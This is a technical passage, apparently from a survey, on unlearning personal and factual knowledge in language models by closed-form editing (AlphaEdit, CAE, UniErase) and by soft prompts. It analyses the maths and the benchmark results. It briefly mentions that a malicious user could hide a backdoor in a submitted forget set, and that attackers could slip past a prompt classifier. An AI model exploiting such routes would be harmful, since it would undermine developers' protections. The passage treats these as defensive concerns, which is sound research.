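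### The closed-form update

With the retained keys protected by $P$, Fang and colleagues drop the retained-key term from the objective. They add a penalty on the size of the change and a term for $K_p$, the keys of facts edited earlier. Writing $R = V_f - WK_f$ for the residual, the editor minimises

$$\lVert \Delta PK_f - R\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

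The published formula has $\lambda = 1$, but Liu, Liu and Li (2026) report in *BetaEdit* that they took their setting, $\lambda = 10$, from AlphaEdit.

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero, and using $P^T = P$, gives

$$\left((\Delta PK_f - R)K_f^T + \Delta PK_pK_p^T + \lambda\Delta P\right)P = 0$$

Let $D = \Delta P$ be the change that the editor actually adds to $W$. Because $P^2 = P$, $DP = D$, and the equation becomes

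$$D\left(K_fK_f^TP + K_pK_p^TP + \lambda I\right) = RK_f^TP$$

so that

$$D = RK_f^TP\left(K_fK_f^TP + K_pK_p^TP + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists whenever $\lambda$ is positive. The matrix $AP$, where $A = K_fK_f^T + K_pK_p^T$, has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $PAP$. None of these is negative, so adding $\lambda I$ makes them all at least $\lambda$. The solution also stays within the allowed directions, because $D$ can be written with $P$ as its last factor using the identity $P(AP+\lambda I)^{-1} = (PA+\lambda I)^{-1}P$.

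Yu and colleagues use this formula for unlearning, with $\lambda = 1$ and no $K_p$ term, but the derivation in their appendix wrongly assumes that $PP^T$ has an inverse. For a projection, $PP^T = P$, and $P$ sends every discarded direction to zero, so it has an inverse only if the editor discards nothing. From this assumption they get $RK_f^T(K_fK_f^T+I)^{-1}$, which no longer contains $P$, and then bring $P$ back with an algebraic identity that does not apply to that expression. Their final formula is still correct for a single round of edits, but the intermediate one would give retained keys no special protection. In the earlier two-key example, it shifts the retained value by 0.3 of the residual.

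### Why close neighbours are hardest to forget

In that example, the forget key is $(1,0)$, the retained key is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the residual is $(-1,1)$. The only direction perpendicular to the retained key is $(0.8,-0.6)$, so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

For a single forget key $k_f$, with $\lambda = 1$ and no earlier edits, the formula reduces to

$$D = \frac{R\,(Pk_f)^T}{k_f^TPk_f + 1} = \frac{1}{1.64}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}-0.39 & 0.29\\ 0.39 & -0.29\end{pmatrix}$$

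The retained value stays exactly where it was. The forget key, which should now return $(0,1)$, returns $(0.61, 0.39)$, so the edit achieves only 39% of the wanted change. For two unit keys at angle $\theta$, the share achieved is

$$\frac{\sin^2\theta}{\sin^2\theta + 1}$$

This is 50% for unrelated keys, 39% at a cosine of 0.6 and about 2% at a cosine of 0.99. Without a size penalty, a large enough update could still make the full change to a close neighbour. The penalty rules out such updates, so the edit makes only part of the change.

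Knowledge that lies close to retained knowledge is therefore forgotten least. This is a drawback for unlearning, because a typical request concerns one person among many similar ones. It may be one reason AlphaEdit is weak at removing knowledge of the famous people in RWKU.

The percentages depend heavily on the lengths of the keys, which in real models are not one. For a forget key of length $c$, the share is $c^2\sin^2\theta/(c^2\sin^2\theta+\lambda)$, which gives these figures:

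| Cosine between the keys | Length 1, $\lambda=1$ | Length 10, $\lambda=1$ | Length 10, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 98% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 95% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 67% | 17% |

The order is the same in every column, but longer keys make it much easier for an edit to succeed. Spreading an edit over several layers, as MEMIT does (layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B), also changes the figures. With many retained keys, $\theta$ becomes the angle between the forget key and the subspace spanned by all the discarded directions, so a fact can be hard to forget even if it does not closely resemble any single retained fact.

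### The term for earlier edits

In sequential unlearning, a later request should not undo the refusals that earlier ones put in place. Fang and colleagues assume that the matrix already returns the intended values for $K_p$, so they only need a term that keeps $\Delta PK_p$ small to protect those values. If an earlier edit missed its intended values, this term preserves the error too. The formula that Yu and colleagues print has no such term, so it leaves earlier refusals unprotected in later rounds.

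The term also helps preserve general abilities by limiting how much the weights change. Edits with overlapping keys tend to push the weights the same way again and again if each is computed without accounting for the others. Liu, Liu and Li prove that including the earlier keys makes the total weight change smaller, provided that successive updates do not oppose one another. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time. With the term, 95.6% of the edits succeeded. Without it, none did, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from about 60 to 10. Doubling MEMIT's weight on retained knowledge, or replacing the earlier keys with random ones, also limited the weight change somewhat but made editing less successful.

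Several requests about one person can conflict with this term because they share a key. A second edit then has to change the value that the term holds in place. Liu, Liu and Li say their method struggles with repeated edits to one subject.

### How approximate the null space is

The guarantee assumes that some directions contain no part of any retained key. In practice, as Liu, Liu and Li point out, $K_rK_r^T$ usually has no zero eigenvalues at all, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. The cut-off creates an approximate one. Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues of up to 0.01 as zero, while Liu, Liu and Li use 0.02. If $\tau$ is the cut-off, the disturbance to the retained values satisfies

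$$\lVert \Delta PK_r\rVert^2 = \sum_{\mu_i\le\tau}\mu_i\lVert \Delta u_i\rVert^2 \le \tau\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

With a cut-off of 0.01, the disturbance is at most a tenth of the size of the weight change. This is small for one edit but can add up over many. Liu, Liu and Li measured AlphaEdit's disturbance on Llama-3-8B over 2,000 edits and found that it kept growing, often beyond MEMIT's. MEMIT penalises the disturbance directly. AlphaEdit drops this penalty on the assumption that $P$ makes it unnecessary, and *BetaEdit* restores it.

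The sample of keys is finite, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes, and this causes further error. Rare knowledge may go unprotected even if the sample includes it. Suppose the editor averages $kk^T$ over 100,000 keys, as ROME's developers did. A key that appears once adds at most its squared length divided by 100,000 to the average in any direction, so it would need a squared length above 1,000 to cross a cut-off of 0.01 by itself. This may partly explain why AlphaEdit damaged retained answers about PISTOL's invented contracts much more than retained real-world facts when Li and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B.

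The projection may protect little at its usual setting. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B exceeded the cut-off, so $P$ was almost the identity matrix and left updates nearly unchanged. When they switched the projection off and kept the size penalty, edit success, success on rephrased prompts and accuracy on neighbouring facts barely changed over most of the range of penalties they tried. Changing the penalty had a much larger effect. All three measures collapsed at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and largely recovered at $\lambda = 10$. The inequality above suggests one reason, since a smaller update also disturbs retained values less.

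Fang and colleagues had reported large benefits from the projection. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts and MEMIT on 65.7%. On neighbouring facts, AlphaEdit got 67.9% correct and MEMIT 51.6%, both well below the unedited model's 89.5%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same figures for AlphaEdit in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. But AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT in its size penalty as well as its projection. The test by Yang and colleagues separates the two, so it is better evidence of what the projection contributes.

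An editor can lower the cut-off so that $P$ discards more directions. When Yang and colleagues did this, accuracy on neighbouring facts rose, but edit success fell sharply. This follows from the geometry, because the discarded directions also contain part of the forget key, and the edit needs that part to take effect. A stricter projection would therefore protect more of the retain set in unlearning, but remove less of the forget set.

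*FisherEdit* replaces the projection with a penalty on each weight, scaled by how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. In Llama-3-8B, it reached 75.7% accuracy on neighbouring facts, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit, and both methods had edit success above 99%. The gain is modest, but it came without the loss of edit success that a stricter projection caused.

### How quickly edits use up the room

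A key with 14,336 entries has only 14,336 independent directions, and edits have to share them with everything else the matrix stores. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projection after every edit:

$$P \leftarrow P - QQ^T$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the new keys still inside the null space. Each new key can therefore remove one direction permanently. If a stream of edits had removed half the directions, a new key pointing in a random direction would on average have only half its squared length left. Edits would therefore weaken long before the last direction was gone.

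AlphaEdit keeps $P$ fixed and relies on the $K_p$ term to protect earlier edits, but each edit still limits how much later ones can change. In the two-key example, only one direction is free. If every new key has the same component along it, the first edit achieves 39% of its intended change, the second 28%, the third 22% and the tenth 9%. A real layer has thousands of free directions, so the decline should be much slower.

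Measurements of that decline are indirect. Lyu and colleagues tracked the size of $PK_p$ in AlphaEdit over as many as 10,000 edits and found that it grew steadily, becoming several orders of magnitude larger than in *EvoEdit*. This quantity measures how strongly earlier edits constrain a new one, not how many directions remain free. It sums the contributions of all earlier keys, so it would grow even with unlimited free directions, and *EvoEdit* keeps it small by design.

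Suresh and Hariharan suggest that a full null space may explain why AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits but had deteriorated by 5,000, though they did not measure the null space directly. A simple count of directions fits their results poorly, because GPT-2 XL has keys of 6,400 entries and GPT-J has keys of 16,384, yet edit success had fallen to just under 50% in both models by 5,000 edits. GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, which should not happen if the edits had permanently filled the null space. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

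*BetaEdit* extends the projection to cover earlier edits by recomputing $P$ every 1,000 edits from the retained and edited keys together. On Llama-3-8B, 89% of CounterFact edits succeeded after 5,000 single edits and 73% after 10,000. When Liu, Liu and Li left $P$ unchanged for 5,000 edits, success dropped almost to zero. At that scale, reserving directions for earlier edits helped much more than it hurt, even though it left fewer directions for new ones.

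## Choosing the prompts to cover and the answer to substitute

The weight-change formulas require a list of questions and a new answer for each. Someone who asks a developer to make a model forget them usually gives only a name, perhaps with a few examples of the model's output about them. The developer then has to decide which questions to cover and how the model should reply.

### Three kinds of substitute answer

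Rewording a question can bring back a deleted fact, and the choice of substitute answer can affect how often this happens. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used ROME to delete single facts from GPT-J, substituting either "I don't know" or the meaningless word "dummy". Both edits succeeded almost completely. But when the researchers reworded each question and sampled 20 replies, the old answer appeared for 29% of the facts after a "dummy" edit and 33% after an "I don't know" edit, so they used "dummy" in their main experiments. They also tested false answers, but ruled them out for practical use because the model would then answer sensitive questions wrongly.

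Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared substitute answers on a much larger request. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors, and made an edit for each of the 400 questions about 20 of those authors. One question asks for the title of a popular book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who writes about leadership. They tried three kinds of answer:

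- The "dummy" answer is that one word, whatever the question.
- The incorrect answer has the form of the true one but is false. Here it credits Hsiao Yun-Hwa with a well-known cookery book.
- The avoidant answer admits ignorance and offers something related, in this case *Pride and Prejudice* by Jane Austen. GPT-4 wrote these answers.

The study tested each kind of answer with three editing methods. ROME changes the weights, and WISE keeps its edits in a side memory. IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing) changes no weights and puts examples of the new answers into the prompt. The table compares their results with those of two gradient methods and the stand-in model, which was not trained on data about the 20 authors.

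| Method | Substitute answer | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | none | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME | "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| ROME | incorrect or avoidant | no score | no score |
| IKE | "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.338 |
| IKE | incorrect | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| IKE | avoidant | below 0.001 | 0.452 |
| WISE | "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.610 |
| WISE | incorrect | below 0.001 | 0.603 |
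| WISE | avoidant | below 0.001 | 0.612 |
| Gradient difference | none | below 0.001 | 0.589 |
| Preference optimisation | refusal | below 0.001 | 0.538 |

Only two combinations passed the forget-quality test, which requires a score above 0.05, and neither clearly succeeded. ROME with "dummy" changed 98.5% of the targeted answers and nearly as many when the questions were reworded, but its locality was only 31%. On the authors the model should have remembered, word overlap with the right answers was 0.089, compared with 0.976 for the stand-in, because the edits had removed most of what the model knew about invented authors in general.

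IKE may have passed with incorrect answers partly because of how the test works. Hossain and Kagal took these answers from the false statements that TOFU provides for computing the truth ratio. Putting one in the prompt makes it more probable, which directly raises the ratio. IKE also leaves the true answer in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the added examples can still get it.

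WISE's high utility is little evidence that it edits carefully. In the software that Hossain and Kagal used, the model generated its replies from the original weights without using the side memory, so the edits did not change the replies.

The two gradient methods failed the test in opposite ways. Preference optimisation taught the model to refuse, but the average truth ratio was 0.55, below the stand-in's 0.67, and the old answers still had a probability of 0.85. Gradient difference removed almost all trace of the old answers from the model's replies, but it raised the average truth ratio to 0.82, well above the stand-in's. Forget quality measures how closely a model matches the stand-in, so a model can fail by suppressing the true answer too much. A developer who only wants the model to stop giving an answer might prefer gradient difference to either edit that passed.

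### Why longer answers broke ROME

ROME turned the model's output into gibberish when the substitute answers were incorrect or avoidant. When Hossain and Kagal asked about the genre of another invented author, the model replied with a string of repeated words such as "the" and "elements". For many other questions it produced nothing, which is why the table has no scores. Fewer than one edit in ten succeeded, and changing the learning rate and the limit on edit size did not help. The same software had succeeded on 96% of edits from zsRE, a standard set of short-answer questions.

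Hossain and Kagal blame the complexity of the new answers together with the number of edits, and note that researchers have mostly tested editors on short outputs. ROME's mechanism suggests how these causes could combine. ROME has to make a whole sentence likely with a single vector, placed at the last token of the author's name. If the editor treats that name as the subject, all 20 questions about an author also share nearly the same key. When every answer is "dummy", the edits need roughly the same value, so later ones change little. But if each answer is a different sentence, each edit has to replace the value that the previous edit just set for nearly the same key, and ROME's exact constraint requires the new value to be applied in full.

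The experiment does not show whether length or variety did more harm, because "dummy" is both short and the same for every question. Giving all 400 questions one long refusal would help separate the two effects.

Gradient-based training seems less sensitive to small changes in the wording of the substitute answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains a model to answer questions on the forgotten topics with "No idea", and forgetting was just as complete with "Don't know that". Both phrases are short and fixed, so the result doesn't show whether long or varied answers would work as well. Refusals also spread a little to related questions. Of 4,000 replies to such questions, 4.2% were refusals or broken repetitions of refusal words, and the rate reached 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

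The kind of answer substituted can matter a great deal in gradient training. In *RWKU*, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer invented descriptions of a famous person to true ones lowered its score on a general trivia test from 53.5 to 25.8. Training it to reply "I do not know the answer" did not lower that score but made its writing more repetitive. False answers therefore look like a poor choice for unlearning, even where they score well on forgetting. *UniErase* avoids choosing a phrase by training a new token to stand for the refusal, and other editing methods have the model write a refusal to suit each question.

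### Turning a name into a list of prompts

According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), developers usually handle a request to forget a person by collecting samples about that person and unlearning those. The result therefore depends on which samples they collect. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) collects every text that contains the person's name, but acknowledges that this misses texts that refer to the person indirectly. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* shows why such gaps matter with the example of a model trained to forget J.K. Rowling, which cannot answer who wrote *Harry Potter* but still gives her name when asked who created the world that includes Diagon Alley.

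*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) adds that a model's knowledge of a person extends beyond a single answer string, so the model can stop giving the listed answers and still retain a trace of the person internally. Some requests cover only certain facts about a person. *FAME* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants a model to forget their contact details or employment history and keep the rest. Closed-form edits are badly suited to such requests because all facts about a person share a key.

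The source of the training text also affects how much a model forgets. *RWKU* supplies only a name and a short description of each person to be forgotten, and its developers had each model write its own training text about the person. Gradient ascent on this text lowered the forget score of Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion weights), which measures remaining knowledge of the person, from 51.8 to 21.6. Wikipedia text about the same people lowered it only to 42.2. The developers suggest that a model's own writing matches its memory more closely, while Wikipedia pages include much that is irrelevant.

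Adding paraphrases of a question to an edit does not always extend the edit to other wordings. Patil and colleagues used ROME to lower the probability of an old answer for a question and five rewordings of it at once, but the extra prompts protected only against those exact rewordings. When they tried new rewordings, the old answer appeared among 20 sampled replies for 29% of the facts, compared with 23% when they had edited the original question alone.

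### Consistency-Aware Editing

Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE), the method of Han and colleagues, removes a model's knowledge of a person through one joint edit that covers many different facts. It addresses a weakness of editors such as MEMIT, which search for a new value separately for each prompt. Two prompts about Jackie Chan, one about his birthplace and one about his films, can then produce changes in different directions, leaving some of the knowledge intact.

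The editor first retrieves the statements linked directly to the person in Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. Templates turn these statements into sentences, and a text-generation model paraphrases them. The editor then runs every prompt through the language model, records the key at the last token of the person's name, and collects the keys as the columns of $K_f$.

Many of these prompts are redundant, so the editor selects among them by singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as

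$$K_f = U\Sigma V^T$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the keys they account for. If $U_r$ holds the first $r$ of them, the score of prompt $j$ is

$$\text{score}(j) = \lVert U_r^T k_j\rVert$$

The editor adds prompts from the highest score down until they account for a chosen share of the total score, such as 95%. A prompt scores well if its key is long and lies in the common directions, even if it duplicates another prompt. The selection still did better than random choice on Han and colleagues' combined score, which is the average of the neighbour score (for retained knowledge close to the person) and 100 minus the forget score. The combined score was 76.1 with their selection and 72.4 with randomly chosen prompts. About 70 prompts were enough for one person.

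Next, the editor looks for a vector $\delta_j$ for each prompt $x_j$ that leads to the answer "Unknown" when added to the hidden state $h_j$ at the last edited layer. The search minimises

$$-\log P(\text{Unknown}\mid x_j;\, h_j+\delta_j) + \lambda_c\left\lVert (h_j+\delta_j) - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{i<j}(h_i+\delta_i)\right\rVert^2$$

MEMIT also uses the first term. The second, with $\lambda_c = 0.05$, pulls each modified state towards the average of those already found. Finally, the editor divides the $\delta_j$ among the layers as in MEMIT and solves one least-squares problem for all the prompts together.

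The least-squares formula shows why alignment could matter. In these models, later words cannot affect the vectors of earlier ones, so every prompt that begins with "Jackie Chan" has the same key at his name, whatever fact follows. Suppose $m$ prompts share the key $k$ and their residuals have the average $\bar R$. With $C = K_rK_r^T$ and $s = k^TC^{-1}k$, the formula changes the value for that key by

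$$\Delta k = \frac{ms}{1+ms}\,\bar R$$

More prompts therefore make the edit stronger. At $s = 1.1$, the average estimated earlier for GPT-J, one prompt closes 52% of the gap in a layer and 70 prompts close 99%. But that gap is the average of the prompts' residuals, which is shorter when they point in different directions. If 70 residuals of equal length were all perpendicular to one another, their average would be 12% as long as each of them, whereas the average of aligned residuals is nearly as long as each one.

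The experiments support this explanation only indirectly. Han and colleagues varied $\lambda_c$ between 0.01 and 0.2 and saw little change in the results, but that range excludes zero, which would switch the term off. They also found that CAE's edit vectors cluster more tightly than any other editor's, followed by AlphaEdit's. But AlphaEdit forgets far less than CAE, so alignment alone cannot be sufficient.

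### Results on famous people

The main test removes knowledge of 100 famous people in RWKU from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time, starting from the original model for each. The forget score is the average word overlap between the model's answers and the right answers on fill-in-the-blank, ordinary and adversarial questions, so lower is better. The neighbour score uses questions about related knowledge. If the target is Stephen King, for example, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining* but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

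| Method | Forget score | Neighbour score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 55.6 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 74.9 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 63.0 |

EMMET is a batch editor that keeps ROME's exact constraint. CAE removed more of the target knowledge than any other method that changes the weights, and it had the highest combined score of all methods. It also lost 18.5 points on neighbouring knowledge, far more than AlphaEdit, which preserved that knowledge largely by leaving the target in place. Broader abilities held up well under CAE, whose score on the general trivia test fell from 53.5 to 52.1, whereas NPO's fell to 41.2.

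A model can get a low forget score by inventing an answer as well as by refusing. One benchmark question is about the nickname Jackie Chan acquired as a construction worker in Australia, and the correct answer is "Jackie". After CAE, the model replied that it could find no information. After MEMIT it answered "The Smiling Assassin", and after AlphaEdit "The Bodyguard". Because the score is based on word overlap, both invented answers count as forgetting, although a person who had asked for deletion might object to them.

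The table's comparison of CAE with NPO is less direct than it looks because the two methods used different material. CAE drew on Wikidata, while Han and colleagues reused the gradient scores published with *RWKU*, whose developers had trained on text written by the model. The choice of material can greatly change a gradient method's result. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran NPO on RWKU with several sets of questions. Material that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia lowered the forget score from 68 to 64, and questions drawn from the model's own memory lowered it to 33. The score for neighbouring knowledge fell from 69 to 65 with the first set and to 40 with the second. Some of CAE's lead over NPO may therefore come from its prompts.

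CAE did less well against a stronger gradient method on ten of the people. That method, from *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, is an adversarial form of NPO. Each training step first searches for a small vector that brings back the forgotten answer when added to the hidden state in an early layer. It then applies the NPO update with that vector in place, so the model learns to withhold the answer even under attack. The table gives the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

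| Method | Forget score | Neighbour score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| CAE | 12.9 | 53.5 | 70.3 |
| Adversarial NPO | 15.5 | 63.4 | 74.0 |
| Adversarial NPO with KL term | 19.5 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| MEMIT | 25.0 | 62.6 | 68.8 |

Adversarial NPO forgot nearly as much as CAE and kept about ten points more neighbouring knowledge. It also did better on adversarial questions, scoring 12.0 against CAE's 19.1 (lower is better). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CAE forgot more (12.4 against 18.7) but again kept less (48.1 against 58.6). Adversarial NPO did better than CAE on both models by the measure that had favoured CAE on 100 people.

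That order is not settled, because CAE's results depend on its prompts. In a separate run on ten people, Han and colleagues replaced the Wikidata prompts with 70 that ChatGPT wrote. CAE then averaged 14.3 on the three kinds of forget question and 70.2 on the two kinds of neighbour question, both better than adversarial NPO. Forgetting was almost the same as in their main ten-person test, but the neighbour average was almost 17 points higher. Han and colleagues nevertheless use this run to argue that the source of the prompts does not matter.

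CAE also worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from another family. The model's score on ordinary questions about ten people fell from 44.7 to 12.6, and earlier removals held when the researchers removed knowledge of five people one after another. CAE needs one 40-gigabyte graphics processor instead of the two 80-gigabyte processors needed for full fine-tuning.

On TOFU, Han and colleagues used CAE to remove 20 invented authors from Llama-2-7B-Chat, again one at a time and with 20 prompts each. The average probability of the old answers fell from 0.99 to 0.15, compared with 0.41 for MEMIT and 0.39 for AlphaEdit, while model utility stayed at 0.63. ROME's utility had collapsed on the same kind of data when Hossain and Kagal put all 400 edits into one model. Han and colleagues avoided this accumulation of edits by resetting the model after each author, so their result does not show that CAE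 could handle all 20 authors together.

### Questions that do not name the person

CAE's forgetting varies widely with the form of the question. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on some of RWKU's question types, where 1 would be complete overlap with the right answer:

| Question type | Before | After CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Role play, such as answering as a historian | 0.52 | 0.07 |
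| Another language | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Instruction to answer, placed before the question | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Reverse question, whose answer is the person | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.30 |

Guessing may account for some of the multiple-choice score. Reverse questions are hard because closed-form edits work in one direction. These questions do not contain the person's name, so the model never produces the edited key and the edit should have little effect. The large drop from 0.88 suggests that the edit has a wider effect, perhaps because the keys of related people and works are close to the person's own. This could also explain the loss of neighbouring knowledge.

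Han and colleagues acknowledge that CAE is weaker when a question does not name the person explicitly, such as when it uses an alias. Their scores only partly support this. On alias questions, Llama-3 scored 0.07 after the edit, one of its lowest results, but Llama-3.1 scored 0.23, more than twice its score on ordinary questions.

Wikidata also has no entry for most private individuals, who are the people privacy law is largely meant to protect. Li, Zhang and colleagues developed MAGE, a system that needs only a person's name or a one-line description. It prompts the model about the person many times and keeps the people, works and events that recur across the replies, on the assumption that the model has firmly memorised what it mentions often. It then prompts the model about each of these in connection with the person and builds a network of associations. MAGE generates questions from random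 walks through this network, weighted towards the strongest links, and uses walks that avoid the person to find a matching set of neighbouring facts to retain.

This procedure also has a security benefit. If people submit their own forget sets, they have to hand over the private details again, and a malicious user could include someone else's data or hide a backdoor in the text. A developer can check a name much more easily. However, the method depends on what the model can recall, and Li, Zhang and colleagues note that TOFU's invented authors yield sparse, weakly connected networks. A private person whom the training data rarely mentions might also yield a sparse network.

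MAGE generates questions whose answer is the entity to be forgotten, a direction that CAE covers poorly. To make a model forget Taylor Swift, it generates questions such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. Li, Zhang and colleagues used these questions with gradient methods, which can train on any question-answer pair. A closed-form edit would have to treat the song as its subject and change the value at the song's title, which could disturb other facts about the song that the model should keep.

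## A learned token that triggers a refusal

Han and colleagues edit a model to answer "Unknown", an ordinary word that the model also uses for other purposes. UniErase, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2025 and later revised, instead adds a new token to the model's vocabulary. The developer trains this unlearning token, written [UNL], so that the model follows it with a refusal, and then edits the model to begin its reply to each targeted question with [UNL]. The training builds on earlier methods that steer a model through its input without changing its weights.

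### Steering a model with learned input vectors

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer. It can also process vectors that don't correspond to any token. In soft prompting, a developer places a few such vectors in front of the prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent until the model gives the desired output. Researchers introduced the technique in 2021 as a less resource-intensive alternative to fine-tuning.

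Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied it to unlearning. They train a set of vectors $\phi$ to minimise

$$L_f + \lambda_1 L_r + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights and the three losses are as follows.

- $L_f$ is the ordinary training loss on the forget set, with a label such as "neutral" or "unknown" in place of the true one.
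- $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, with the true labels.
- $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without $\phi$, also on the retain set.

The experiments cover classification and multiple-choice questions, not free text. Bhaila and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each data set so that it had something to forget. For film reviews, which the model had to label as positive or negative, the forget set contained 1,425 reviews that mention certain people. For restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, it contained about 5,000 reviews on similar subjects. In the multiple-choice task, the model had to forget questions about hazardous biology and keep general science. The table gives the share of correct answers on the training data.

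| Data | Forget set, no prompt | Forget set, with prompt | Retain set, no prompt | Retain set, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.7% | 13.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 99.5% | 55.0% | 99.3% | 89.7% |
| Science questions | 98.1% | 5.4% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The columns with and without the prompt show results for the same model weights, so anyone who can run the model without the learned vectors gets all the old answers back.

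Even with the prompt in place, the model does not behave as if it had never seen the data. Guessing would score about 50% on the reviews and 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so scores of 13% and 5% mean the model is giving the substitute label. Before unlearning, it correctly labelled 96% of film reviews that mention the same people but were not in its training data. A model trained without the forget set would probably label most of those reviews correctly too, because judging a review's tone does not require remembering the review.

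Bhaila and colleagues conclude that soft prompting beats fine-tuning, but its lead over gradient difference is uneven. On film reviews, gradient difference nearly matched it, with accuracy of 13.8% on the forget set and 97.2% on the retain set. On Yelp, gradient difference forgot much less, with accuracy of 79.7% on the forget set, but it kept 99.2% on the retain set. The soft prompts were also trained for ten passes through the data, while the fine-tuning methods were trained for one.

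The trained part has only 1.19 million numbers by the researchers' count, compared with 6.74 billion weights in the model. This saves memory but little time. One pass through the film reviews took about 1,020 seconds of processor time, roughly as long as with gradient difference, because the gradients still have to travel back through the whole model to reach its input.

### Corrupting the prompt

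A related method avoids computing gradients through the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a small, separate classifier to recognise prompts that concern the forget set. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system alters the prompt's embeddings before passing them to the language model. It leaves all other prompts unchanged.

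The alteration affects only the first number in each token's embedding, and the developer has to learn only its strength, $\rho$. Let $m_i(\rho)$ be the altered model's score on measure $i$, such as accuracy or word overlap, and let $\hat v_i$ be an estimate of the score that a retrained model would get. The developer minimises the average gap over $n$ measures,

$$d(\rho) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|m_i(\rho) - \hat v_i\right|$$

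by trying a slightly larger and a slightly smaller strength and moving towards the better one:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho - \eta\,\frac{d(\rho+\epsilon) - d(\rho-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ the size of the trial change. Each step only requires running the model, so the method suits models that would take too much compute to fine-tune. Liu and colleagues applied it to 100 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion weights. The estimate $\hat v_i$ takes the place of a retrained model, which is unavailable. For a multiple-choice test, the estimate can be the score from guessing.

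A developer with an accurate classifier could return a stock refusal instead of using corruption. Liu and colleagues reject this option because they want to imitate a model retrained without the forget set, which would be very unlikely to reply with a stock phrase. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, want a clear refusal.

The protection fails when the classifier misses a prompt, because the original model then answers and still has all the information it was meant to forget. Liu and colleagues assume that attackers write prompts resembling those the classifier was built for, which leaves out an attacker who finds an unusual way to ask. They also assume that users reach the model only through a chat window or a programming interface and don't have access to its weights. For requests about people, they train the classifier on the entire forget set, so the operator has to keep a component trained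 to recognise the data that the operator was asked to delete.

### Why UniErase needs a new token

Yu and colleagues argue that soft prompts do not achieve real forgetting because they change a model's replies without changing its parameters. They wanted the model itself to produce the refusal, with no added prompt or classifier. Closed-form edits can change the weights, but they need a new object to replace the old one, and no token in the vocabulary means "I have forgotten this".

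Choosing an ordinary word such as "I" as the edit's target does not ensure a refusal, since many true answers also begin with "I". To make a complete refusal likely, the edit must fit a whole sentence with a single vector, and ROME failed badly at this when Hossain and Kagal gave it long answers. With a trained token, the edit has to make only that token likely, because the token has already been trained to trigger the rest of the sentence.

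UniErase also avoids the conflict between edits that share a key, which may have ruined those long-answer edits. It gives every question to be forgotten the same target, [UNL], so edits about one author should need similar values. Using the word "dummy" as the target has the same advantage, but it leaves the user with a meaningless reply.

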